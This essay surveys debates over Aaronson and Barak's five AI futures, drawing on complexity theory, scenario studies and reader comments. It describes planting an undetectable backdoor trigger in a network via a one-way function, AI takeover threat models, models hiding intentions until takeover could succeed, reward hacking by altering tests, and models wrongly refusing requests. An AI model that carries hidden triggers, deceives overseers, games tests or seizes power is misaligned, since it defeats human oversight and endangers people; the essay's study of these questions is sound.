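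Goldberg and colleagues let the short programs consult an oracle for problems in the polynomial hierarchy. They proved that the standard test is then easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild test is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Excluding Heuristica for the hierarchy is therefore equivalent to showing that the mild test is easy whenever the standard one is. They proved a version of this for algorithms that only have to work on average. For the worst case, they found an oracle that makes the standard test easy and the mild one hard, so a proof would have to use methods that can fail when an oracle is added.

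Researchers have not yet ruled out any of the worlds, but they know much more precisely than they did in 1995 what doing so would take. According to *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023), a provable collapse of the worlds would create a surprising link between the study of how long proofs must be and the study of how large circuits must be.

### Is there anything similar for AI?

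A similar result for the AI worlds would show that one answer in the flowchart forces another. To exclude Singularia, for example, someone would have to show that if civilization does not recognizably continue, the result must be bad.

A reader called lewikee made a similar argument. He wrote that without a lot of alignment work, the transformed worlds would overwhelmingly be cases of Paperclipalypse, because a self-improving AI has so many more ways to end up with goals that conflict with ours. Aaronson answered that this follows if one pictures a superintelligence as a more or less random draw from all possible ones. He compared this to the mistake, in complexity theory, of treating the functions people care about as random, when a random function has many properties that almost none of them share. The AI systems people actually build might be just as atypical. Lewikee replied that he had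 meant those systems, and that they could still rewrite their own rules as they improved.

They disagree about which distribution of AI systems to consider. The theory of average-case complexity begins with a similar question about distributions of problem instances, which Impagliazzo could answer by considering every distribution that an efficient procedure can generate. Nobody has a comparable definition for the AI systems that people might build.

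Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, ruled out three worlds in a few lines. He dismissed Futurama and AI-Dystopia because he could not see intelligent agents being content to remain tools, and could easily see people turning intelligent tools into agents. He could just about imagine progress stopping, as in AI-Fizzle, but thought people were running out of tasks they could say AI would never do. This left only Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Each step is a prediction about how AI systems or people will behave, and each is easy to doubt.

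Of the five worlds, AI-Fizzle comes closest to being a fact that someone could discover. A reader, NoGo, pointed out that it depends mainly on what the technology can achieve, while the choice among the other four depends much more on politics, economics and society. Whether more computing power will keep producing more capable systems is a factual question, much like whether factoring is hard. But governments might also be able to stop AI from developing, so even a complete theory of what is technically possible would not rule out AI-Fizzle.

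### Outcomes and the worlds behind them

Daniel Paleka, who commented soon after the post appeared, objected that Aaronson and Barak had classified outcomes rather than the underlying worlds that lead to them. If we wrote down every way the next few decades could go, in full detail, and grouped these histories by how they end, each of the five names would label one group, and each description in the post would be of a typical member. The groups look well separated because Aaronson and Barak picked typical members that are far apart. Paleka saw no reason to expect clear borders between the groups. Two histories that differ only in a single person's decision might end up in different groups.

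Suppose two countries have the same robot police and the same law requiring a minister to sign an order before the robots may break up a protest. In one country the minister signs and democracy collapses, while in the other the minister refuses and democracy survives. The first country might end up in AI-Dystopia and the second in Futurama, even though their AI systems are identical.

Paleka concluded that the scheme gives no guidance for action. A classification of worlds is useful if it helps people decide what to do in each one. Impagliazzo's does, because people who knew they lived in Minicrypt would stop looking for public-key systems and hand out secret keys in advance. But people would learn that they live in AI-Dystopia too late to avoid it. Paleka later repeated the criticism elsewhere and added that the title had made him expect more, because Impagliazzo's paper had named important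 concepts.

He is right about the continuing worlds. Aaronson and Barak describe the technical assumptions of Futurama and AI-Dystopia as similar, so nobody can use those assumptions to predict which of the two to expect. But his objection is weaker for the scheme as a whole, because some of the worlds differ in their underlying conditions. In one version of AI-Fizzle, the resources needed for better performance grow too steeply, while in the transformed worlds AI systems no longer need people to supply data or hardware. People can look for evidence about either claim and prepare differently depending on what they find.

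Aaronson and Barak said they wanted to make assumptions explicit, which is a more modest aim than Paleka's standard. They did this fairly well for how much AI changes the world, but less well for whether that change is good or bad. They do not say what would make the owners of AI behave better in Futurama than in AI-Dystopia, or what would make the AIs of Singularia kind.

Other readers still found the labels useful. One called matt observed that some people who work on alignment worry about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia, while others worry about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia. "No wonder they do not agree on anything," he wrote. Another commenter, looking back later, called the post an important contribution at the time because it laid out the extreme cases more clearly, and also praised the replies. This is compatible with most of Paleka's criticism, since labels can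 help two people discover that they are arguing about different futures even if they don't help either person decide what to do.

### Starting from conditions

In March 2023, a month before the post appeared, the AI company Anthropic published scenarios closer to what Paleka wanted. They differ in how hard it is to align AI systems with their developers' intentions. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, and people can prevent it only with a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control systems much more capable than themselves, so they should not build them.

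Each of Anthropic's scenarios calls for a different response, and people cannot choose which one is true. In this respect the scenarios are more like Impagliazzo's worlds than Aaronson and Barak's are. The resemblance is imperfect because alignment might be much harder for some kinds of AI than for others, and people choose which kinds to build.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used more conditions. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Others include whether anyone can download very powerful models, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to binding limits on AI development. The alignment condition is met if a known method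 reliably ensures that AI systems share their developer's goals, even when people can no longer give accurate feedback.

The think tank was looking for causes that decision-makers could act on, so it set aside factors that mostly follow from others. It left job loss out of its nine factors because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. Aaronson and Barak, by contrast, use massive job losses to describe AI-Dystopia.

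Nine yes-or-no conditions give 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical cases. For example, they dropped an arms race between the United States and China in which AI does not speed up AI research, because they doubted that governments would treat AI as an urgent enough matter of national security without that speed-up. They also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they considered such futures unlikely.

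These exclusions are judgments, unlike the 11 that reduce Impagliazzo's 16 combinations to five, so a future that the researchers dropped could still happen. Like Aaronson and Barak, the researchers gave no probabilities for the futures they kept.

The finished study, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, also has five scenarios, but each starts from a list of baseline assumptions and has more than one ending. In the first, the Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, AI agents struggle with long tasks, and investors lose interest. At the start of 2027, a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough with a training run five times larger than that of any public model.

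In one ending the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash, but by 2029 AI is cheap and widely available, and people see it as just another tool. In the other ending the run succeeds. A rival company soon matches the result and releases its model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the safeguards, and automated hacking spreads until ransomware disrupts retailers and local governments.

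The first ending resembles AI-Fizzle, and the second is at least a mild AI-Dystopia. Two nearly identical histories have ended in different worlds, as Paleka warned. But Özcan and colleagues show where the histories diverge and which decisions matter afterwards, such as whether to release the model and whether to take the company's cybersecurity warnings seriously. Policymakers could use this information, though the nine conditions and all the endings are harder to remember than Aaronson and Barak's flowchart.

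### Combining the two schemes

Nick Drozd, another reader of the post, suggested crossing the five worlds of complexity with the five worlds of AI, which gives 25 combinations, and asked whether all were equally plausible. If P ≠ NP, there are sudokus that even a superintelligent AI cannot solve, and he asked whether this limits the transformed worlds.

Computational hardness probably puts few limits on AI systems. Computers solve ordinary sudokus almost instantly, and the puzzle is NP-complete only when the grid can be any size. A superintelligence could also overtake humanity without solving every hard problem, because it would only need to do better than people, who face the same mathematical limits.

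Machine learning has a similar gap between theory and practice. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit computes, or even do slightly better than guessing on typical ones. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* adds that this does not conflict with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that practical systems meet such a general standard.

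The combination of Algorithmica and AI-Fizzle looks the least plausible of the 25. Impagliazzo expected much of artificial intelligence to become trivial in Algorithmica, so it is hard to see how AI could disappoint people there if they had a practical algorithm for NP problems. The combination is still possible, because governments could forbid people to use the algorithm.

Drozd also asked whether several AIs could use cryptography to communicate with one another. Codes would fail on typical messages in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, because none of these worlds has one-way functions. Drozd was therefore too strict in thinking that an AI could crack any code in general only in Algorithmica. In Minicrypt, AIs could talk privately only if they already shared a secret key, as copies of one system could. People would be able to listen in on systems from rival companies that met over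 a public channel.

Bill Kaminsky asked what he saw as a more specific version of Drozd's question. It concerned interpretability, the effort to work out from a neural network's internal structure what it is computing. Many such tasks are NP-complete or harder for networks in general. Kaminsky asked whether we might be lucky enough to live in a "Heuristica" of interpretability, where people could modify their networks to make these tasks manageable in practice.

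He had in mind the work of Adnan Darwiche at the University of California, Los Angeles, on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Darwiche translates such a network into a circuit. The translation takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once and makes later questions easy to answer. In one useful kind of circuit, the parts that feed into an AND gate never share a variable, so a computer can handle each part separately.

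This works best for networks that look like trees. A network's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree, and many NP-complete problems about networks take time proportional to the network's size multiplied by roughly 2 to the power of the treewidth. A treewidth of 10 multiplies the time by about a thousand, and a treewidth of 50 by about a quadrillion. Kaminsky admitted that the translation was impractical with known techniques. Even toy networks for recognizing handwritten digits could grow a thousandfold, and networks that had been state of the art a few years earlier might grow by a factor of millions or billions.

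Kaminsky's scenario is not quite Heuristica, however. Tree-like problems are easy in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds, so Kaminsky's plan depends on building networks with the right structure rather than on which world is real. In Heuristica, many interpretability tasks would be easy for nearly all the networks that any efficient procedure produced.

If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no method can efficiently find the hidden trigger in every network that has one. A network's builder could pick a secret x, compute y = f(x) for a one-way function f, as Grouse does to beat Gauss, and make the network behave normally unless its input contains a string that f maps to y. An inspector could examine every part of the network and find this check, but would have no efficient way to find an input that sets it off. A method might still work on networks that nobody has designed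 to resist it.

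## Do the five worlds come down to capability and alignment?

A reader of Aaronson and Barak's post, called jonathan, thought the five worlds differ only in how capable AI becomes and whether people align it. On this view, if capability never improves much, alignment doesn't matter and the result is AI-Fizzle. Medium capability leads to Futurama if people align AI and to AI-Dystopia if they fail. High capability leads to Singularia if they align it and to Paperclipalypse if they fail.

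| Capability | Alignment succeeds | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | AI-Fizzle | AI-Fizzle |
| Medium | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| High | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

Someone might prefer this reading to the flowchart because capability and alignment are at least partly properties of AI systems, which researchers can test. With the flowchart, people can agree on all the facts about a future and still disagree about whether civilization recognizably continues in it or whether the result is good. The reading also suits the two transformed worlds, where the AIs far exceed humans and don't need them, so people's fate depends almost entirely on how the AIs are disposed towards them.

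Another reader, Tyson, thought alignment still matters when capability is low. He believed the AI of 2023 was already powerful enough to lead to dystopia or cataclysm. AI-Fizzle involves only limited harm by definition, so if Tyson is right, a halt in progress would not guarantee it, because a government could still build a police state with existing technology.

### Obedient machines

Capability and alignment do not explain the difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds in which AI advances greatly and civilization continues. They have much the same technology and differ mainly in who holds power and who benefits. AI-Dystopia can come about even if AI obeys its owners.

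Suppose an interior ministry tells an AI system to identify everyone at a protest from street cameras and cancel their train tickets. The system does exactly what the ministry intended, makes no mistakes, and stops when told to. The protesters would have been better off if the system had been badly aligned and ignored the order.

Futurama can include systems that people do not trust and therefore keep within limits. The AI in a Futurama could then be less well aligned than the AI in an AI-Dystopia, in which case jonathan's table would have the two worlds reversed.

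One could defend the table by counting an AI as aligned only if it serves the values of everyone it affects. The ministry's system would then be misaligned, and AI-Dystopia would go back into the right-hand column. But nobody could tell whether a system is aligned just by examining it, because the same software would become misaligned if a cruel ministry replaced a decent one. Alignment would cover politics as well as engineering, and the table would no longer explain why one world is better than the other.

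The same ambiguity affects the transformed worlds. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one person would be aligned with that person, and everyone else would depend on his character. The AIs of Singularia, by contrast, look after people without necessarily taking orders from them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people have a decent sense of what success means for today's systems, but that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly. He treats this as a separate problem from whether it would want to follow the instructions. So "alignment succeeds" may mean following the owner's wishes at medium capability and caring about people's welfare at high capability.

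Capability doesn't clearly separate the worlds either. If an AI could do any job but cost more than the worker it replaced, the world might still look like AI-Fizzle. An AI that far exceeded every human scientist but only answered questions might remain a tool, as in Futurama. In the transformed worlds, AIs also act on their own goals and supply their own hardware and energy, and a system could be just as capable without doing either.

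*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that people should prepare for a wide range of disorienting developments as well as alignment. It rejects the view, which it attributes to many people who expect superintelligent AI, that the outcome is effectively all or nothing and depends on alignment alone. The obedient ministry system supports Forethought's position, since people can solve alignment, in the sense of getting AI to do what its owners want, and still end up in AI-Dystopia.

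### Alternatives or phases?

Jonathan objected to the scheme because he saw low, medium and high capability as phases rather than alternatives. He thought humanity would almost certainly pass through all of them unless it explicitly decided to stop. If the current approach to AI fizzled, people would try others. If they built AI that transformed the economy but was not yet superhuman, they might be stuck there for a while, but surely they would eventually get further. He was very concerned with reaching a good version of the final phase, and other questions seemed minor to him by comparison.

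Aaronson and Barak had already acknowledged that humanity could move from one world to another. Jonathan goes further and expects the movement to go in one direction and end in Singularia or Paperclipalypse. His claim depends on the predictions that AI will meet no permanent obstacle and that nobody will stop it for good.

He made the first prediction because he saw many reasons to doubt that such an obstacle exists and none to expect one. But Aaronson and Barak's comparison with nuclear fusion suggests that AI could be stuck for decades without anyone ever discovering a fundamental limit.

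The second prediction is about politics. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues for the decision that jonathan treats as an exception. It proposes that people "close the Gates", at least for a while, to superintelligence and to general AI that they can't control, and build many other kinds of AI that remain human tools. In Aaronson and Barak's terms, this is a plan to reach Futurama and stay there. But if the gates stay closed only for a while, jonathan could say that the plan just delays the next phase.

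Even if jonathan is right about the order, the middle phase may still be important. If it lasts for 80 years, most people alive today will spend the rest of their lives in it, and whether it resembles Futurama or AI-Dystopia will matter more to them than anything that happens after it. The middle phase also affects the last one. Tyson argued that the more dysfunctional the world becomes, the less able its people will be to solve big problems later, including the risk that AI will wipe them out. For example, if the rulers of an AI-Dystopia built a superintelligence, few people would have any say in what it was for.

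### The empty place on the graph

Malcolm S drew a graph with the amount of change on one axis and the value of that change on the other. It avoids the problem with obedient machines because it doesn't use alignment. AI-Dystopia is at (1, −1), a moderate change for the worse, whether the machines or their owners cause it.

The five worlds form a V lying on its side, with AI-Fizzle at its point. The size of the benefit or harm always equals the amount of change, so a world that changes a great deal must be either wonderful or terrible. Malcolm pointed to what he called a big hole at (2, 0), where change is radical but neither good nor bad on balance. His example was *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of "ems", human minds copied from brains and run on computers. As Malcolm understood him, Hanson considered such a mixed future far more likely than Singularia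 or Paperclipalypse. Malcolm increasingly agreed, though the ems in particular did not persuade him.

Malcolm had first asked for a scenario in which the world changes dramatically and fairly quickly, and whether the result is good is a matter of opinion. Aaronson answered that the post covered this, because the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. Malcolm pointed out that those two worlds involve only moderate change. Where the change is large, the post's outcomes are utopia or extinction, which leave little room for disagreement about whether they are good.

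He was right about this, but a score of 0 can mean either that everyone agrees the gains and losses roughly cancel out, or that half of humanity scores the future at +2 and the other half at −2. A society of ems could easily divide people in this second way. Those who believe that a copied mind is a person might see billions of new people leading worthwhile lives, while those who believe that it is only a program might see a growing economy with no one left to enjoy it.

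In May 2023, Aaronson posted *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, an hour-long conversation in which he and Hanson tried to describe possibilities other than doom. A commenter there, JimV, in effect proposed another place on the graph when he suggested adding the question "Will it be great?" to the branch where civilization continues. His example of a great future was the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's science fiction novels, where wise and benevolent AIs rule. On Malcolm's scale that would be somewhere near (1, +2), which is also empty.

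### Good compared with what?

Any such graph needs a zero point, and moving that point can change the order of the worlds. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Nate Soares (2022) ranked outcomes on a much larger scale. Soares is a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. Soares sorted the possible futures of all the space humanity could ever reach into seven classes.

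| Outcome | Standard |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilizations |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
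| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares's example of Unconscious Meh is a universe full of molecular paperclips, so on his scale Paperclipalypse scores about the same as an empty universe, and a future full of suffering scores lower. An AI-Dystopia that spread through space and made most lives not worth living would therefore rank below Paperclipalypse, although Malcolm gave AI-Dystopia −1 and Paperclipalypse −2. The scales differ because Malcolm compares outcomes with the present, and extinction destroys everything good about the present, while Soares compares them with an empty universe.

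Futurama also does worse on Soares's scale. He believes that the best possible future would look unrecognizably alien and that people could reach it only with the help of superintelligent AI, so giving up such AI permanently would be a catastrophic mistake. If humanity somehow never built it, he guessed, humanity would have a 50% chance of being overpowered by evolved aliens, a 30% chance of being overpowered by alien-built AI, and a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe. He called numbers of this kind rough and off-the-cuff. Even if one ignores the aliens, Futurama might look like a terrible waste compared with the best that anyone could have done, although it looks good compared with 2023.

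Another reader of the original post, Isaac Grosof, objected to Aaronson and Barak distinguishing Singularia from Paperclipalypse by what happens to humans, because he did not feel especially tied to his own species. He defined Singularia as any future in which some kind of beings lead interesting, fulfilling and joyous lives, and Paperclipalypse as one in which nothing interesting, fulfilling or joyous ever happens again.

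If AIs replaced humanity and went on to write music, fall in love and explore the galaxy, Aaronson and Barak would have to call the outcome Paperclipalypse because humans would be extinct, but Grosof would call it Singularia. On Grosof's view, an AI could fail every test of alignment with human wishes and still bring about a good future.

Yudkowsky and Soares have some views in common with Grosof. Soares believes that machines can be people and hopes that humanity's descendants will include new kinds of minds, an outlook he calls cosmopolitan. A participant in the discussion of his essay explained that someone who values digital minds is more cosmopolitan than someone who values only biological ones, but added that a person who embraced every difference in values would seem to have no preferences left. Soares disagrees with the optimists mostly about what will happen. He expects AI built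 with anything like current techniques to leave a "valueless wasteland", with no joyous machines in it.

Tyson raised the opposite worry, that an AI might have excellent values and get rid of us anyway. It might want to fill the galaxies with happy, sympathetic creatures, decide that humans were a scourge, and choose whales, gorillas or elephants as our successors. Tyson wanted a test of a good future that an impartial judge could accept and that was also good for humans. In the discussion of the conversation with Hanson, he brought up hummingbirds, which have existed for about 22 million years, and asked whether any AI-Fizzle, Futurama or AI-Dystopia on Earth could last a million years without a serious risk of killing them all. The flowchart gives each future a single answer, even though the same future might be Futurama for people and extinction for hummingbirds.

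### Would a superintelligence kill everyone by default?

Jonathan's table does not show which of the two transformed worlds is more likely if people build a superintelligence without first learning how to align it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace split the argument that this would be catastrophic into steps and listed the gaps she saw in each. One step is that superhuman AI could take control of the future from humans, either rapidly, through an overwhelming technology or strategy, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources. Such an AI is dangerous only if its goals also conflict with ours, and the readers of Aaronson and Barak's post argued mostly about its goals.

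Yudkowsky joined the discussion and objected that Paperclipalypse does not require an AI with a single odd goal such as making paperclips. He imagined a mind produced by machine learning, with thousands of small desires. It could easily satisfy 90% of them, but satisfying the other 10% would use up all the nearby galaxies.

For example, suppose the mind has 1,000 desires, and one planet's resources can satisfy 900 of them. The other 100 have no upper limit, so the mind can always use another planet and will eventually want ours. People survive only if one of its desires happens to be for them to live happily, which Yudkowsky considers too specific to arise by accident. It therefore makes no difference to us whether the mind has one uncontrolled goal or a thousand.

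This argument works only if some of the desires are insatiable. Shion Arita, another commenter, saw no reason to expect that. He wrote that humans may want to spread through the galaxy because natural selection shaped them to copy themselves, and that nothing similar is pushing the AI systems people build. The argument also assumes that the mind would organize the whole world to best satisfy its desires as a whole. The commenter red75prime doubted that a mind that did not already work this way would choose to start, since it should notice that its current statement of its desires might be wrong and that it would have no chance to correct it later.

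Barak did not think that replacing one strong goal with many changed much. He defined a strong goal as one that implies using up all the nearby galaxies, and he could not think of any that humanity has. Most people would recoil from any aim, however noble, that consumed even the Earth's resources. A reader called Jisk replied that Barak had missed the point, because among thousands of mostly weak goals, a few would be strong by chance. Goals that nobody chose would be random, and therefore all-encompassing.

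A reader called Ilio answered with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if you pick both ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, nobody can say how often random goals would be insatiable without describing the process that produces them, which for AI systems is mainly training.

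### What training leaves behind

Lewikee believed that most self-improving AIs would end up with goals that conflict with ours, and doubted that training would keep an AI to its intended goals. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, yet they also enjoy music, which would have been hard to predict. He compared building such an AI to pointing a car west, tying down the steering wheel, putting a brick on the accelerator and expecting the car to keep going west.

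Aaronson thought the comparison worked only because a car doesn't know it is about to hit a tree, whereas an AI would start out knowing the whole intellectual output of humanity. He added that many aspects of alignment had so far become easier as language models improved, since people could tell a model how to behave and it would understand.

A commenter called Nick was not convinced. A few months earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had taken on an unwanted personality called Sydney. Later training on human feedback had prevented this in OpenAI's own chatbots, but Nick thought developers still had to create an unaligned model before they could align it, which would be more dangerous with a more capable model. Aaronson blamed Microsoft for ignoring known precautions. He then refined his claim, saying that alignment gets easier as an AI better understands what people want, and harder as its failures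 become more serious.

An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand his victim. Aaronson makes a good argument against the idea that AI systems are random draws from all possible minds, but it does not show that the systems people build will be kind. He did not claim that it did, and said it left him not knowing.

Barak had a different reason to doubt that an AI's goals would be narrow. He wrote that deep learning succeeds largely because a system that learns to do well on one measure also develops many other abilities. Developers train a language model only to predict the next word, for instance, and they care about everything else it picks up. This counts against an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. But it also means that training produces things that developers did not specify, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

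### Would it want to keep us?

Barak also argued that any intelligence would have a reason to conserve other species, because nobody can predict the distant future well enough to know which ones may turn out to be useful. Harvard manages its endowment carefully because it intends to last for centuries, and an AI that intended to last would be careful for the same reason. Even if it could see centuries ahead, it would presumably want to survive longer than that. Barak thought intelligent carbon-based life would very likely be useful to it at some point.

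A reader named Paul accepted most of this but found little comfort in it. He argued that an AI that might someday need humans could keep a few in small zoos, or store human DNA and make new people when it wanted them. Either way, it would stay in complete control. Free humans would be a danger to it because they might build a rival AI with other goals.

Paul's reply answers Barak's argument if the AI values people only for their possible uses. If humanity survives in zoos, the outcome isn't Paperclipalypse, because people aren't extinct, and it isn't Singularia either. If Barak is right that a superintelligence would conserve humanity, and Paul is right that it would do so in zoos, the flowchart omits the most likely outcome.

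Barak later asked lewikee why AIs with whole galaxies at their disposal would bother to kill everyone on one planet. If we discovered a small island where *Homo erectus* still lived, we probably wouldn't destroy it, because many people would care about its inhabitants. But whether AIs would care about us is disputed. An insatiable AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes would take the Earth as well as the galaxies.

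### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares argue their case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject its conclusion but called it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The book's claim is narrower than its title. It applies to superintelligence built under something like present conditions and with techniques close to current ones, as the LessWrong review *Book Review* explains. The reviewer agreed with the claim after adding the word "probably".

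Barak replied in September 2025 with *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He liked the authors' honesty and agreed that nothing makes AI safe automatically, but he found their view too "binary". In the book's story, an AI called Sable acquires its own goals during a single run on difficult mathematics problems. Barak expects capabilities to keep growing continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times, so that no single moment separates ordinary AI from superintelligence. People would see many accidents of increasing size long before an AI could kill everyone, and could learn from each one.

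He also questioned the book's distinction between machines that engineers craft and AI systems that they grow. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code, but people can still use it and change it. He thought developers have more control over their models than parents have over their children. ChatGPT may give a wrong answer, but it does not take up a different occupation from the one its developers intended, as a child might.

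Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that continuity does not remove the problem. He argued that people can observe their failures and learn from them only up to some point, after which "failure kills the observer". The methods people develop before that point still have to work after it, however smooth the transition is.

An online supplement to the book illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could test him by making him pretend dictator of your town. But the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

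Barak thought that AI would provide many Bobs, each with somewhat more real power than the last. One might do an intern's work, and later ones might manage a team, then a town, then a province. The disaster would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. He considered this very unlikely but not impossible. He compared the problem to a long series of small steps, in which people use what they learned from the first *n* models to align model *n* + 1.

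The two sides disagree about whether the step to an AI that could seize power is like the earlier steps. One commenter remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself show that a method will fail. Another replied that this change gives the AI a new reason to misbehave, because a takeover is not worth attempting until it could succeed. That seems a real difference, and Barak's series of small steps does not remove it, but it shows only that the last step is riskier than the others, not that people are bound to fail at it. Similarly, a participant in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) thought the case for doom might be plausible without a radical discontinuity in AI progress, but could not see how it could be certain.

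Both sides cite existing models as evidence. Barak noted that hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, which they would not do if developers could not shape the systems. A critic replied that the methods for doing so still don't work reliably even in the easy cases, because models wrongly refuse some requests, wrongly answer others, and sometimes delete whole codebases. The critic wanted developers to nearly eliminate such failures on tasks well within a model's abilities before building anything stronger.

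There is also evidence that models that behave well under light training often get worse when developers train them harder on the same measure of success. One commenter cited reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, such as a programming system that alters the tests instead of fixing the program. Barak accepted that things can be different at larger scale, but he expected people to be able to see when they got worse.

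Whether they could observe it depends on when AI systems learn to hide their intentions. Another commenter explained that if systems can do so reliably above some level of ability X, but can take over the world only at a much higher level Y, people could study deceptive systems only below X. Their methods would then have to keep working up to Y. The systems they had studied might also be a poor guide, because a schemer that gets caught may differ in important ways from one that doesn't. Barak expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next and to become visible well before superintelligence. He conceded that people might explain away the failures they saw, and wrote that humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all" rather than missed its only one.

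## Which futures do critics say are missing?

Readers of Aaronson and Barak's post soon proposed futures to add to the five. Malcolm S suggested one of the first, a society of copied minds. Others imagined futures in which people merge with machines, suffer under them, or slowly become irrelevant.

An earlier list covered some of these futures. A commenter called Nikola pointed out that the physicist Max Tegmark described 12 scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*. In one, people, cyborgs and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect property rights. In another, an AI keeps some people like zoo animals. In a third, people confine a superintelligence and can use the wealth it creates for good or bad purposes. Aaronson and Barak do not describe this arrangement.

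### What readers wanted to add

Aaronson at first divided John Preskill's cyborg scenario among three of the existing worlds, but he later admitted that readers could rightly fault him and Barak for omitting cyborgs and "mind-melds". The scenario is hard to classify partly because all five worlds treat people and AI as separate parties, with AI serving people, looking after them or killing them. If people gradually replaced parts of their brains with AI, it would be unclear whether humanity had survived, and therefore whether civilization recognizably continued.

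A commenter called Christopher proposed two worlds, one of which is "Suffocalypse". In it, researchers make an AI care about people enough to keep them alive, but try it out before it shares the rest of their values. The AI might keep everyone drugged in tiny cages or make people fight in a boxing ring forever. Civilization does not continue and the result is not good, so the flowchart leads to Paperclipalypse, even though Paperclipalypse leaves nobody alive to suffer. The flowchart classifies results only as good or not good, so it does not separate extinction from something worse.

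Christopher's other world, "Automatic-Dystopia", is a tyranny that benefits no one. The AI is a tool that cannot improve itself. A dictator might build a fully automated police state and die without an eligible successor, leaving the machines to keep running it. Or companies might own one another in a loop. For example, A might own 60% of B, B 60% of C, and C 60% of A. People own the other 40% of each company but can be outvoted every time. If AI runs all three, they can go on acquiring factories without ever passing any wealth to people. This would be bad on almost any view, but it is debatable whether civilization recognizably continues when nobody is in charge.

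Another reader, MyName, thought that companies run by AI were the most likely outcome if AI did not fizzle. In "Autocapitalism", AI agents create and run companies that pursue profit more efficiently, and probably more ruthlessly, than today's companies do. They exhaust resources, as in Paperclipalypse, and divide society, as in AI-Dystopia, and there is no person to jail for the harm. MyName thought that good regulation or enlightened self-interest could still make this future turn out well. Autocapitalism is again hard to classify by whether civilization recognizably continues, because it has features of both a continuing world and a transformed one.

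Two readers imagined futures with many AIs that have different goals. Sid described millions or billions of agents whose goals conflict with people's. None could do much alone, and they would not all unite against humanity, but people would struggle to shut them all down and would have to compete with them for resources. Isaac Duarte doubted that a GPT 8.5 would see GPT 8.4 and 8.6 as siblings and join forces with them. He expected rival AIs to compete for computing power, and some to help people if another went rogue. Such struggles might never end, so it is hard to say whether the result is good.

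Ilya Zakharevich worried about an AI that was "street-smart" but not wise. It would outwit everyone else but fail to plan far enough ahead or gamble recklessly, and eventually destroy itself along with us. One of his examples was an AI that bets "triple-Kelly". The Kelly rule tells a gambler what share of her money to stake for the fastest long-run growth. On an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time, the share is 20%. After six wins and four losses, she is up 22%. If she stakes triple that share, 60%, each time, the same wins and losses leave her with only 43% of her money, although the odds favored her on every bet. A street-smart AI could end civilization this way without getting anything it wanted, but the flowchart classifies such an ending only by whether the result is good, so it doesn't distinguish a blunder from a successful plan.

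A reader called fred suggested that humanity, rather than AI, might fizzle. AI would do all the work, people would get free food and healthcare, and few would bother to learn anything hard. They would leave every important decision to AI and change as wolves did when they became pet dogs. Fred added that dogs had, from their own point of view, aligned a much smarter species with their interests. Aaronson called this the best insight in the thread and imagined an AI master giving him complexity problems to solve and bring back between his teeth. In such a future, nobody could say exactly when civilization stopped being recognizable, and people might disagree about whether a contented pet has a good life.

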